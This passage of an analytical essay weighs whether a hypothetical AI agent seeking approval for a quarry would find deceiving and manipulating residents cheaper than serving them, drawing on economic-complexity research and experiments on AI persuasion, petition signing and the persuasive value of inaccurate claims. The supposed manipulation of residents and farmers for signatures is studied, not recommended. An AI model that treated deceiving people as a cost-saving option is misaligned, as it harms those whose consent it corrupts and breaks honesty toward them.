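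Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack, but a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. They propose to change these payoffs by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. Ordinary trade has the same structure. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5, compared with 3 for an honest exchange, but a court that enforces the contract can cut the cheat's payoff to 2. A single treaty between humans and AIs would not work, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Billions of small deals might work, because each is small enough to enforce in court and together they are worth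 more than anything either side could seize now.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, the alternative to trade is violence, so their argument applies only partly to manipulation. It does apply to fraud, which they list among the things the law could punish once AIs have wealth to lose. In terms of the repeated-dealing model, property and contracts raise *k*, and courts raise *d*. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post by Matthew Barnett, discusses the same proposal as an alternative to ever tighter control of AIs. It acknowledges that it looks risky to give AIs legal rights in response to signs that their goals conflict with ours.

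Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to answer the standard objection that AIs would have no reason to hire humans once AIs do every job better. Comparative advantage is the principle that what matters in trade is what each side gives up by doing a task. Suppose an AI could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines and would need an hour to inspect the quarry's dust filters. A resident would need four hours and charges $20 an hour. The AI does better to pay the resident $80 than to give up $1,000, even though it is four times as fast. A commenter defending the paper in an online discussion, also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, concedes that trade could eventually stop benefiting humans but expects it to continue for much longer than most people assume.

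How much longer depends on whether AI labour stays scarce, and the answer looks shaky on this point. If the AI can start another copy of itself for 50 cents an hour, an inspection costs it 50 cents instead of $1,000, and the resident has to match that price. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange is worthwhile, but the wage may be too low to live on.

The choice between serving and manipulating people depends on more than the value of their labour, though. The quarry agent needs the residents' consent, which is valuable because the law requires it, and which no copy of the agent can supply. People keep that bargaining power for as long as their votes and signatures decide anything. But a signature obtained by deception opens the quarry just as well, so people need some way to detect deception as well as something to offer. An AI that needed nothing from people would have no reason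 to manipulate them either, though that would be bad for humans for other reasons.

### Help that costs a few cents

The most direct argument is that informational service costs little. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Anthropic charged $5 for a million tokens of input and $25 for a million tokens of output when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI's reply averaged 294 words, or about 390 tokens, which would cost about one cent at that rate. Rereading the conversation before each reply adds about another cent. Ten replies about someone's tax return would therefore cost about 20 cents, or rather more if the model reasons at length before answering. Helping all 10,000 residents would cost the quarry agent around $2,000, which is less than it would pay for a doctor's first week.

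A misleading word costs an AI as much to generate as a helpful one. But a persuader has to pay to reach people, whereas people seek out help. Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of people who talk to general-purpose chatbots each week in the hundreds of millions, and these people come by choice. In the earlier example with invented prices, a message cost $2 per resident reached and $200 per supporter won. Tax help at 20 cents per resident would also cost $200 per supporter if it won over only one resident in a thousand.

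The argument from repeated dealing is also stronger when serving people takes few resources. If serving uses up 1% or 2% of what the agent wins, it beats manipulation in every row of the table above, including those with weak detection and a short horizon. The agent then has very little to gain by deceiving anyone, unless deception wins it something that help cannot.

Cheap help often wins little support because it is cheap. If tax advice costs the quarry agent 20 cents, it costs every other AI 20 cents too, and residents can already get it elsewhere without owing the quarry anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that when people automate something, its value tends to fall along with its cost of production. People feel little gratitude for a service anyone can get for free. To win support with information, the agent needs to offer something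 residents cannot get from a general chatbot, such as honest daily dust readings from its own site, and it would have to pay for the sensors as well as the text.

Even when AI is available, people may use it for little of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Usage has grown a great deal since, but their explanation still applies. People need time to change their habits and to learn where a new tool goes wrong. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also not written down anywhere an AI could read it.

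Answers can also be wrong, and finding that out may cost far more than the answers did. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had already spotted the problem. An agent saves money by not checking its advice, but the people who rely on that advice may be harmed. An honest adviser also needs figures that someone has measured, whereas a dishonest one can invent them. Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners could hardly tell true answers from invented ones, so a careless or dishonest adviser could undercut an honest one wherever facts are expensive to establish.

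People also want goods and services that information can't replace. A family living beside the quarry can learn for a few cents what dust does to a child with asthma, which filters work, and how to apply for a grant to buy them. But they still need somebody to make, deliver and install the filters.

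## How much capability it takes to make complex goods

Even a dust filter takes fine synthetic fibre, a machine that lays it evenly, a way to test what gets through, and roads and electricity reliable enough to keep the factory open. Each of these is a production capability, meaning an input such as a skill, tool, supplier or institution that must be present before anyone can make the good. (The term does not refer to how capable an AI system is.) The first premise in the argument that manipulation is cheaper is that an AI lacks too many of these inputs to provide material service cheaply.

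Nobody has a complete list of the capabilities needed to make a filter, let alone a car. Economists who study *economic complexity* work around this by looking at which economies make which products. If only a few economies make computer chips, and those economies also make other things that few others can, then chips probably need capabilities that are hard to bring together. In 2009 César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann used this reasoning to create two scores, one for economies and one for products.

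### Scoring economies and products

The scores usually come from export data. Large countries export more of nearly everything. India, for instance, exports more medicines than Denmark, but it also has a vastly larger population. Researchers therefore correct for size with a ratio called *revealed comparative advantage*, which Huang and Chen (2025), in *Across Time and (Product) Space*, explain as follows:

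**revealed comparative advantage = product's share of the economy's exports ÷ product's share of world exports**

If chips make up 10% of an economy's exports and 4% of the world's, the ratio is 2.5. Researchers usually say that an economy specialises in a product when the ratio is at least 1. They then replace each ratio with a one if it meets that threshold and a zero if it doesn't.

In a very small table of this kind, economy A makes chips, cars and shirts, B makes cars and shirts, and C makes only shirts.

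| | Chips | Cars | Shirts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ubiquity** | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

Diversity is the number of products an economy specialises in, and ubiquity is the number of economies that specialise in a product. Neither is a good measure of capability by itself. *Economic Complexity and trade* (Paniagua, 2026) gives the example of raw diamonds, which may be rare without needing many capabilities. Distinguishing diamonds from computer chips requires looking at what else their exporters make.

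Hidalgo and Hausmann's method does this by defining each score in terms of the other:

**economic complexity index (ECI) = average score of the products an economy specialises in**

**product complexity index (PCI) = average score of the economies that specialise in a product**

The definitions are circular, but one can start with any reasonable numbers and keep averaging. If each economy's starting score is its diversity, A has 3, B has 2 and C has 1. Chips then get 3, because only A makes them. Cars get 2.5, the average of 3 and 2, and shirts get 2. Averaging the products' scores gives the economies new scores of 2.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 2 for C. Another round gives them 2.375, 2.3125 and 2.25.

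The scores are all drifting towards 2⅓. If every economy and every product had that score, the definitions would hold perfectly, but the result would be useless, since everyone would be tied. The useful information is in how far each economy is from the tie along the way. These distances shrink to a quarter of their size in each round, but they always stay in the proportions 2 for A, −1 for B and −4 for C. Those are the economies' ECI scores, apart from a final rescaling that sets the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. On the same scale, chips score 2, cars 0.5 and shirts −1. Cars, for example, get the average of A's 2 and B's −1. (In linear algebra, this pattern is the second eigenvector of the table's averaging matrix. The first eigenvector is the tie.)

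### Why a high score does not mean making many things

Hidalgo, who helped to create the public data site OEC (Observatory of Economic Complexity), now rejects the idea that the index measures diversity. The site still describes it partly in those terms, with countries scoring higher if they make many different products that are specialised and hard to copy. The index can also look like a refined way of counting products in the small table, where the economy that makes the most products scores highest.

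Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, begin with a model that has only one capability. Each economy has it with probability *r*, and each product needs it with probability *q*. Production fails only when the product needs the capability and the economy lacks it, so apart from a constant:

**output = 1 − *q* × (1 − *r*)**

For a demanding product with a *q* of 0.8, an economy with an *r* of 0.9 produces 0.92, and one with an *r* of 0.3 produces 0.44, less than half as much. If *q* is only 0.1, the two economies produce 0.99 and 0.93. The more capable economy makes more of both products but has a large lead only in the demanding one.

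Hidalgo and Stojkoski then calculate export shares from these outputs. They prove that economies with above-average capability specialise in products with above-average requirements, and that the rest specialise in the less demanding products. The ECI therefore separates economies with above-average capability from those below the average. In their example with five economies and six products, the two most capable economies specialise only in the three most demanding products. The middle economy, which has exactly average capability, specialises in all six. Ranking economies by their number of products would put it first, but the ECI correctly puts it in the middle, with scores of 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 for the five economies.

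The small table gave a different impression because it left out the step with export shares. C exports only shirts, so shirts make up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. For at least one of the others, shirts must then make up a smaller share than they do worldwide, so it would lose its 1 in the shirts column. Hidalgo and Stojkoski blame the same shortcut for the close link between diversity and capability in earlier theories.

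The results for several capabilities come from simulation. With 100 economies, 1,000 products and ten capabilities, the ECI ranked the economies perfectly by *r*, whereas diversity peaked at an *r* of about 0.8. The ECI still tracked average capability when 60% of each economy's capability levels was random, but not when the random part reached about 65%. A single score therefore works only if economies that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Economies must also differ in what they are relatively good at. If economy A were three times as productive as economy B in everything, both would have the same export shares and the index could not distinguish them.

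This theory fits countries such as Singapore and Switzerland, which score highly although they are fairly specialised. But Cristelli, Gabrielli and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Intangibles*, found that developed countries export a wide range of products, from very simple to very complex, while less developed countries export mainly what most other countries also export. Both findings suggest that complex goods come from places with many capabilities, and an AI starting from nothing would be worse off than the poorest of these economies.

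### Chains and crowds

One reason that complex goods are hard to make is simple arithmetic. Hidalgo and Stojkoski trace their model to the economist Michael Kremer, who used the arithmetic to explain development, and to the physicist William Shockley, who used it in 1957 to explain why some researchers are so much more productive than others. Production takes a number of steps, and failure at any one of them ruins the product. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and there are *n* steps:

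**chance of a finished product = *p*ⁿ**

A producer that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step product 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed less than 1% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% raises output about 62-fold. For a product with only five steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 77% to 95%, which is useful but would not keep a less reliable competitor out of the market.

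Unlike making a complex good, persuading a crowd can succeed even if most attempts fail. If 1,000 people receive a message that works on 5% of them, about 50 will change their minds, and even at 1%, about ten will. A factory that got each of 100 steps right only 5% of the time would practically never finish anything. This is probably the best reason to think that a weak AI would find persuasion easier than production.

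The comparison is a little unfair, however, because it includes every step in making a product but only one step in persuasion. Before a campaign can persuade anyone, it needs a working model, a list of people to contact, a channel that delivers the messages and a platform that doesn't block them. If each of these has a 95% chance of working, the campaign has an 81% chance of getting started. Serving people can also be like persuading a crowd once the preparation is complete, because a clinic that fails one patient can still help the next.

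Producers can also check their work. If the 95% producer notices every failure and gets one more try at each step, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it finishes the 100-step product 78% of the time. The benefit depends on the cost of another try. An AI writing a program may spend only a few cents to find an error with a test and fix it. A chip factory that spoils a batch of wafers loses the materials and weeks of work. The way failures compound over many steps is therefore a much stronger argument against material service than against informational service.

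Manipulation, too, is a chain in which every step must succeed when it requires several particular people to comply. Suppose the quarry's access road must cross land belonging to 20 farmers, all of whom have to sign. If the agent has a 90% chance of manipulating each farmer into signing, which would be remarkable, it has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 signatures. To have a 90% chance overall, it would need a 99.5% chance with each farmer. If a simple majority were enough, a 90% chance with each farmer would make success almost certain, and even a 60% chance would be enough about three times in four. Requiring everyone's consent therefore protects against manipulation much better than a majority vote.

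These figures hold only if the farmers decide independently. If they tend to follow one another, the chance that all of them sign is higher than 12%. They may also warn one another, so one farmer who sees through the deception could lead all 20 to refuse.

Needing everyone's consent is a problem for an honest agent too. It needs the same 20 signatures, and if a fair offer wins over each farmer 90% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 is also 12%. But the honest agent can respond to a refusal more easily, because it can ask what is wrong and improve the offer, although the other 19 farmers may then want the same terms. A manipulator has to try a new trick on someone who may already be suspicious.

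### The complexity of digital advertising

Trade data suggest that persuasion needs more production capabilities than it has seemed to so far. Stojkoski, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *The Growth, Geography, and Implications of Trade in Digital Products*, estimated how much each country exports in sectors such as cloud computing, video games and advertising. Customs officers do not record these exports, so the researchers combined the revenues of about 8,500 firms with data on app purchases in 60 countries and used machine learning to fill in the gaps. They then added the results to export data on more than 1,200 categories of physical goods and calculated complexity scores for the digital and physical products together.

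Digital sectors were more complex than physical goods on average, and digital advertising was the most complex digital sector. It still ranked first in the version published in 2024, *Estimating digital product trade through corporate revenue data*, which covers 15,515 firms and 31 digital sectors. The supplementary ranking includes only digital sectors, so it does not show where digital advertising would rank among physical goods. But because digital sectors are more complex on average, digital advertising is presumably more complex than the typical physical good.

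By these estimates, the advertising business depends on capabilities that few economies have. This is a problem for the view that influencing people is the simple option, because the LessWrong series on AI as a civilisational risk used advertising as its main example of how easy it is to change people's behaviour.

This result is weaker than it looks, partly because a product's score depends on where firms report their revenue. The main estimates assign revenue to the countries where subsidiaries are resident for tax purposes, which moves a good deal of it to places such as Ireland and Luxembourg. If engineers in California build an advertising system and a subsidiary in Dublin sells it, the sector takes on Ireland's score. Countries' scores are also averages of their products' scores, so these sales can raise Ireland's score in turn. When Stojkoski and colleagues assigned all revenue to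 the firms' headquarters, the number of countries behind 80% of digital exports fell from six to three. Advertising would probably still score highly under that method, because the United States is the largest of these exporters and has a complex economy, but the score would depend on even fewer countries.

That concentration is a bigger problem than tax. Suppose economy A in the small table is also the only one that sells souvenir spoons. The columns for spoons and chips would be identical, so the index would give both products the same score. It can score diamonds as simple if their exporters make little else, but it can't identify a simple product that only a sophisticated economy happens to sell. Advertisers go where the audience is, so a few very large platforms could dominate the business even if many countries were able to build one. Stojkoski and colleagues checked whether digital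 exports look concentrated only because there are so few digital sectors. They compared them with random sets of physical goods with about the same total trade, and digital exports were still more concentrated. That rules out the small number of sectors as the explanation, but the pull of large audiences could still be the cause.

The rest of the ranking is another reason for caution. In the 2023 version, operating systems and office software came just behind advertising, and mobile applications were the least complex digital sector. In the 2024 version, the top two were advertising and ebooks, and online food ordering was last. Selling ebooks is unlikely to take more production capabilities than writing an operating system. The estimates seem good enough to show that digital sectors come from complex economies, but not to show which digital sector needs the most capabilities.

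Advertising's high score also doesn't favour informational service over persuasion, because many informational services score highly too. Stojkoski, Utkovski and Kocarev (2016), in *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity*, found that services were generally more complex than goods, but their data had only 12 broad categories of services and ten of goods. Juhász, Wachs and colleagues (2024), in *The Software Complexity of Nations*, argue that trade data miss much of what countries can do with software, because code crosses borders without passing through customs. They scored countries by the programming languages that people there use in public projects, and these scores overlapped only partly with the ones based on trade, patents and research. The 2024 estimates of digital trade leave out AI chatbots, so they don't cover the tool that the quarry agent would use.

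These scores concern how hard it is to build an advertising industry, with its data centres, automated auctions and enormous audiences. The quarry agent can open an account and buy advertisements without building any of that, just as a clinic can buy vaccines without knowing how to make them.

### Buying instead of building

The complexity indices rank economies and products against one another. They don't measure the resources an agent needs to make something. A score of 2 doesn't mean that a product takes twice the resources of one with a score of 1, and a product's score can change because other countries start exporting it, even if it is made the same way as before. De Wettinck, De Bruyne and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development*, note that the capabilities behind the scores include regulation, infrastructure and social norms. An agent that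 opens a clinic in a rich country can use the roads, courts and medical schools already there. Huang and Chen think that neither theory nor data has settled whether a higher score means more capabilities.

A product can be very complex to make but cheap to buy. According to Más Colombia's *These are the most difficult products to make in the world*, polarising film, which reduces glare on screens and in sunglasses, tops the OEC's complexity ranking of physical goods. South Korea is one of the main exporters, and world trade in the film came to $7.8 billion in 2021. Very few economies can make the film well, but consumers can buy it in a pair of polarised sunglasses.

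No firm has every capability its product needs. Carmakers buy chips, chipmakers buy machines and chemicals, and a clinic rents its building, hires its doctor and orders its medicines. The quarry agent could also use the mining company's money to buy what it can't make or do itself. It would need to choose suppliers well and check what they deliver, which is mostly office work of a kind AI systems can already do.

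Scarce capabilities do make goods more expensive. Hidalgo and Stojkoski extend their one-capability model to include prices. If demand for every product is equally strong, the price is proportional to:

**1 ÷ (1 − *q* × (1 − average *r*))**

Suppose the average economy has a 20% chance of having the capability. A product that needs it half the time then costs about 1.7 times as much as one that never needs it, and a product that always needs it costs five times as much. The price rises faster as the product needs the capability more often, so an agent that wants to give people very complex goods may find them expensive. But the agent can pay five times the price instead of developing a capability that four-fifths of economies lack.

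Buying from many suppliers also requires many things to go right. If a clinic depends on 20 suppliers and each delivers on time 90% of the time, all 20 will be on time only 12% of the time, the same chance the agent had with the 20 farmers. But the agent can arrange a backup for each supplier, which it can't do for a farmer whose land the road has to cross. If the backups are equally reliable and fail independently, each delivery has a 99% chance of arriving on time, and all 20 will arrive on time 82% of the time.

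Some things are not for sale at any reasonable price. A doctor may refuse to move to the district, and an official who grants licences is not supposed to sell them. Buying also requires money, which an agent with few resources may not have. An AI can sometimes earn it by selling informational service. If it sells tax help for $5 that costs it 20 cents to provide, 13 sales will pay for a clinic visit at the invented price of $60. Competition from other AIs would probably lower the $5 price. A lack of money also limits persuasion when the agent has to buy exposure.

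The first premise is therefore quite plausible for an agent that has to make everything itself, but much less plausible for one that can pay people to do it. An AI that works for a company will usually be able to pay them. An AI acting secretly against its owner's wishes might not, because suppliers want contracts and payment, and either could expose it.

Whether an AI could do without suppliers depends on how much physical production it can run alone. Robots weld car bodies and move silicon wafers with little help, and some factories run for hours or days with nobody on the floor. But in late 2026 people still install and repair most of the machines, keep materials coming and deal with unexpected problems, so AI and robots can't yet run the whole supply chain of a complex good. Even if they could do 95 of the 100 steps in making a dust filter, the filter could not be finished until people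 did the other five. The AI would need fewer people than a factory does today, but it would still have to pay or persuade them.

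## How far AI conversation changes minds, and for how long

An AI that needs people for some of the steps in making a dust filter could try to talk them into helping. Whether that is cheaper than paying them depends heavily on the share of people who change their minds, which researchers have estimated in several very large experiments. All the experiments begin with someone who is already talking to the AI, so they leave out the cost of getting people to start a conversation.

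*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a particular stance, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants' agreement with the model's stance rose by an average of 9.4 points on that scale.

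Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. People who read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 points, and those who talked with the model moved 3.6 points more than that.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and on that trend a hundredfold increase would add only 3.2. The later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size.

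Information about the listener helped least, adding an average of 0.4 points. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on such details along with age, gender and political views. The quarry agent would apparently gain little from compiling a file on each resident.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. Adding a second model to choose the replies worked better. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would move the listener most. This increased the persuasive effect of the open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint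 of the same study, reports that it raised one small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger.

The predicting model learned from 56,283 conversations, which would cost about $187,000 at the $3.33 each that Barnes allowed for practice conversations. The improvement was modest, and only 0.6 points for the most advanced models, so we can infer little from it about what her $100 million would buy. But a small organisation could evidently afford to make an open model noticeably more persuasive.

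Combining the best model, instructions and training would move people an estimated 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Those results don't show whether a person could do as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments totaling 18,978 typed conversations. The first three experiments concerned opinions on ten British policy questions. The researchers randomly assigned each listener to an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

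The human persuaders were skilled, and most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some were the top performers from a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 online workers. The debaters included four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more persuasive conversations in their careers.

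| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. (The AI's lead in the last row comes from a comparison within one experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.) In the first two experiments, no person's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average. The best individual, a coached debater,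 moved listeners 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI did.

Among listeners who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. This is the most useful result for estimating costs, but the 48% can't go straight into the cost formula, because some of these people might have switched after any conversation, or without one. The AI's lead over the human persuaders, about 16.5 percentage points, avoids this problem.

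Typed conversation between strangers suits a machine that can produce a 294-word reply in under a second. A resident's doctor, an old friend, or a canvasser on the doorstep might be more persuasive than any of these debaters.

Political campaigns rarely send a debater to each voter, so advertising is a more realistic comparison for AI conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American policy questions. The main measure was the share of people who took the persuader's side. In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared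 with 5.9 for a video. The researchers adapted the 5.9 figure from an earlier experiment.

The AI was therefore between 1.5 and 2.3 times as effective per person as the video. It would win supporters more cheaply only if getting someone through a conversation costs less than that many times as much as getting them to watch the video. That would be hard to achieve, because the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

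The effect also varied by model. In the second experiment, which used models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 had the smallest, 11.8. At the same price per conversation, persuading the same number of people would cost about 60% more with Grok.

### Why speed helps

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can say. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a debater's pace and length, taking about 92 seconds over a reply of about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

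The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners' views moved. Similarly, in the *Levers* experiments, a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. A model told to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted views less than either.

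But each further claim seems to persuade less. The slowed AI moved people nearly 10 points with its 12 claims, or about 0.8 points per claim. At full speed, the AI made 25 more claims and moved people another 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. A debater would need much more time to make those 25 claims, but an AI can make them for a few cents, so it is worthwhile for the AI to continue long after a person would sensibly stop.

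The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. Yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either each of the debaters' claims was more effective, or something other than their claims also helped persuade listeners. Slowing the AI also made listeners enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, although their ratings of its arguments fell further.

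A more serious difficulty is that when Chen and colleagues gave their models the same kind of instruction to rely on information, it did not help on average. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not associated with larger changes of opinion either. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested something to do, such as calling a state representative. That may be partly because a chatbot makes such suggestions once the listener is already starting to agree.

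### From opinions to signatures and money

An agent that needs a signature gains nothing if a resident agrees a little more but doesn't sign. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, or about one extra signature for every eight conversations, and by 19.7 points in the second, or about one for every five.

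The AI conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, and changed opinions mainly among those who did not. If the quarry has sympathisers who have never written to the council, an AI can probably get letters of support from them more easily than from the quarry's opponents.

The second experiment also helps assess the premise that deception or pressure takes less effort than honest argument. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including some that used pressure or feelings like guilt. One told the AI to make people imagine regretting it if they did nothing, and another told it to lead them through a series of increasingly firm promises. Instructions to present facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. The promises increased signatures by 20.6 points, and an AI that could use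 all the methods increased them by 23.7.

Persuading with facts therefore took about six conversations per extra signature, while the combined approach took a little over four, or about a third fewer. Not all of that reduction comes from pressure, because the combined approach could also use facts and help people plan when and how to sign. Planning help is fairly harmless and produced a gain of 21.2 points by itself. None of the eight versions was entirely open, though, because the researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

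Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how far a method changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. This is limited evidence, because they compared only eight methods and the effects on signing varied little, from 16 to 24 points. Still, it means that one can't safely predict the number of signatures from a shift in opinion.

In the fourth of the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and talking to a canvasser increased them by 6.6 pence.

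The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost about £23, even with no gaps between conversations. Five replies from the same AI model would cost less than 10 pence at the prices Anthropic charged in early 2026. The £1 limit lowers both fundraising totals but doesn't change how the canvassers' pay compares with the cost of the AI. The researchers also paid about £12 an hour for the listener's time, or £2 for ten minutes, which is more than nine times what the AI raised.

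### What accuracy is worth to a persuader

In the expert-persuader experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. In the *Levers* experiments, AI fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination overall, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

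The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that, among set-ups with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims, since a model may keep going after it has used up the facts it can state reliably.

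An agent that counts only its own costs still has a reason not to check its claims. If a claim costs one cent to write and nine cents to verify, a verified claim costs ten times as much as an unverified one and persuades these listeners no better. The agent has no reason to prefer lies while it has plenty of true claims, but nothing in this calculation stops it from lying once those run out.

An AI has the fewest true claims to draw on when its conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that argued for conspiracy theories with one that argued against them. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to the AI that promotes the theories. But when they told the AI to use only accurate information, its ability to promote the theories dropped sharply. If the quarry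 really will cover the village in dust, the agent probably can't get the same result with honest arguments, and deception will take less effort.

Arguing against conspiracy theories worked better than promoting them by some other measures. It produced more large changes of belief, and it greatly improved the social media posts that participants later wrote for a mock site, while promoting the theories had little effect on their posts. Later corrections could also undo the false beliefs. An honest persuader may therefore get some help from what its listeners go on to post, and a dishonest one can lose the people it convinced if someone corrects them. Accuracy may be an advantage after a conversation, even though it was not one during the conversations with these paid participants.

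### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the listeners from their first three experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The listeners from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

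More of the effect remained at shorter follow-ups. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a side experiment in which paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, so about 60% remained.

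These results suggest that most of the loss happens in the first few weeks and that what remains fades slowly. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months, but almost none would have if it had kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month. This is only a rough picture, because the experiments used different models, topics and people.

For an agent that needs people to hold a view on a particular day, fading raises the price:

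**cost per changed outcome on the day = cost just after the conversation ÷ share of the effect that remains**

In the earlier example with invented prices, each new supporter cost $200. If the council votes on the quarry ten months later and support fades in the same proportion as these opinions did, each remaining supporter will have cost about $1,360. The agent can avoid most of this increase by waiting until the week before the vote to persuade residents. It avoids all of the increase if residents act immediately, because a signature or donation remains after the opinion behind it fades.

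Fading is therefore a small problem for an agent that needs one decision at a known time, but a large one for an agent that needs goodwill for the 20 years a quarry might operate, because that agent has to keep persuading the same people. Nobody has shown whether a fifth conversation with the same resident would work as well as the first, and the expert-persuader experiments do not establish whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

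Serving people is also ongoing work, but patients return to a clinic because they want treatment, while a persuader has to find a way to get the resident talking again each time.

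## What it costs to reach people and change their minds

Getting a resident to talk completes only the first of John Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The share of a population that a campaign changes is the product of the two:

**share who change = share who receive the message × share of receivers who accept it**

If one resident in ten reads the quarry agent's message and one reader in five accepts it, the agent wins over 2% of the district.

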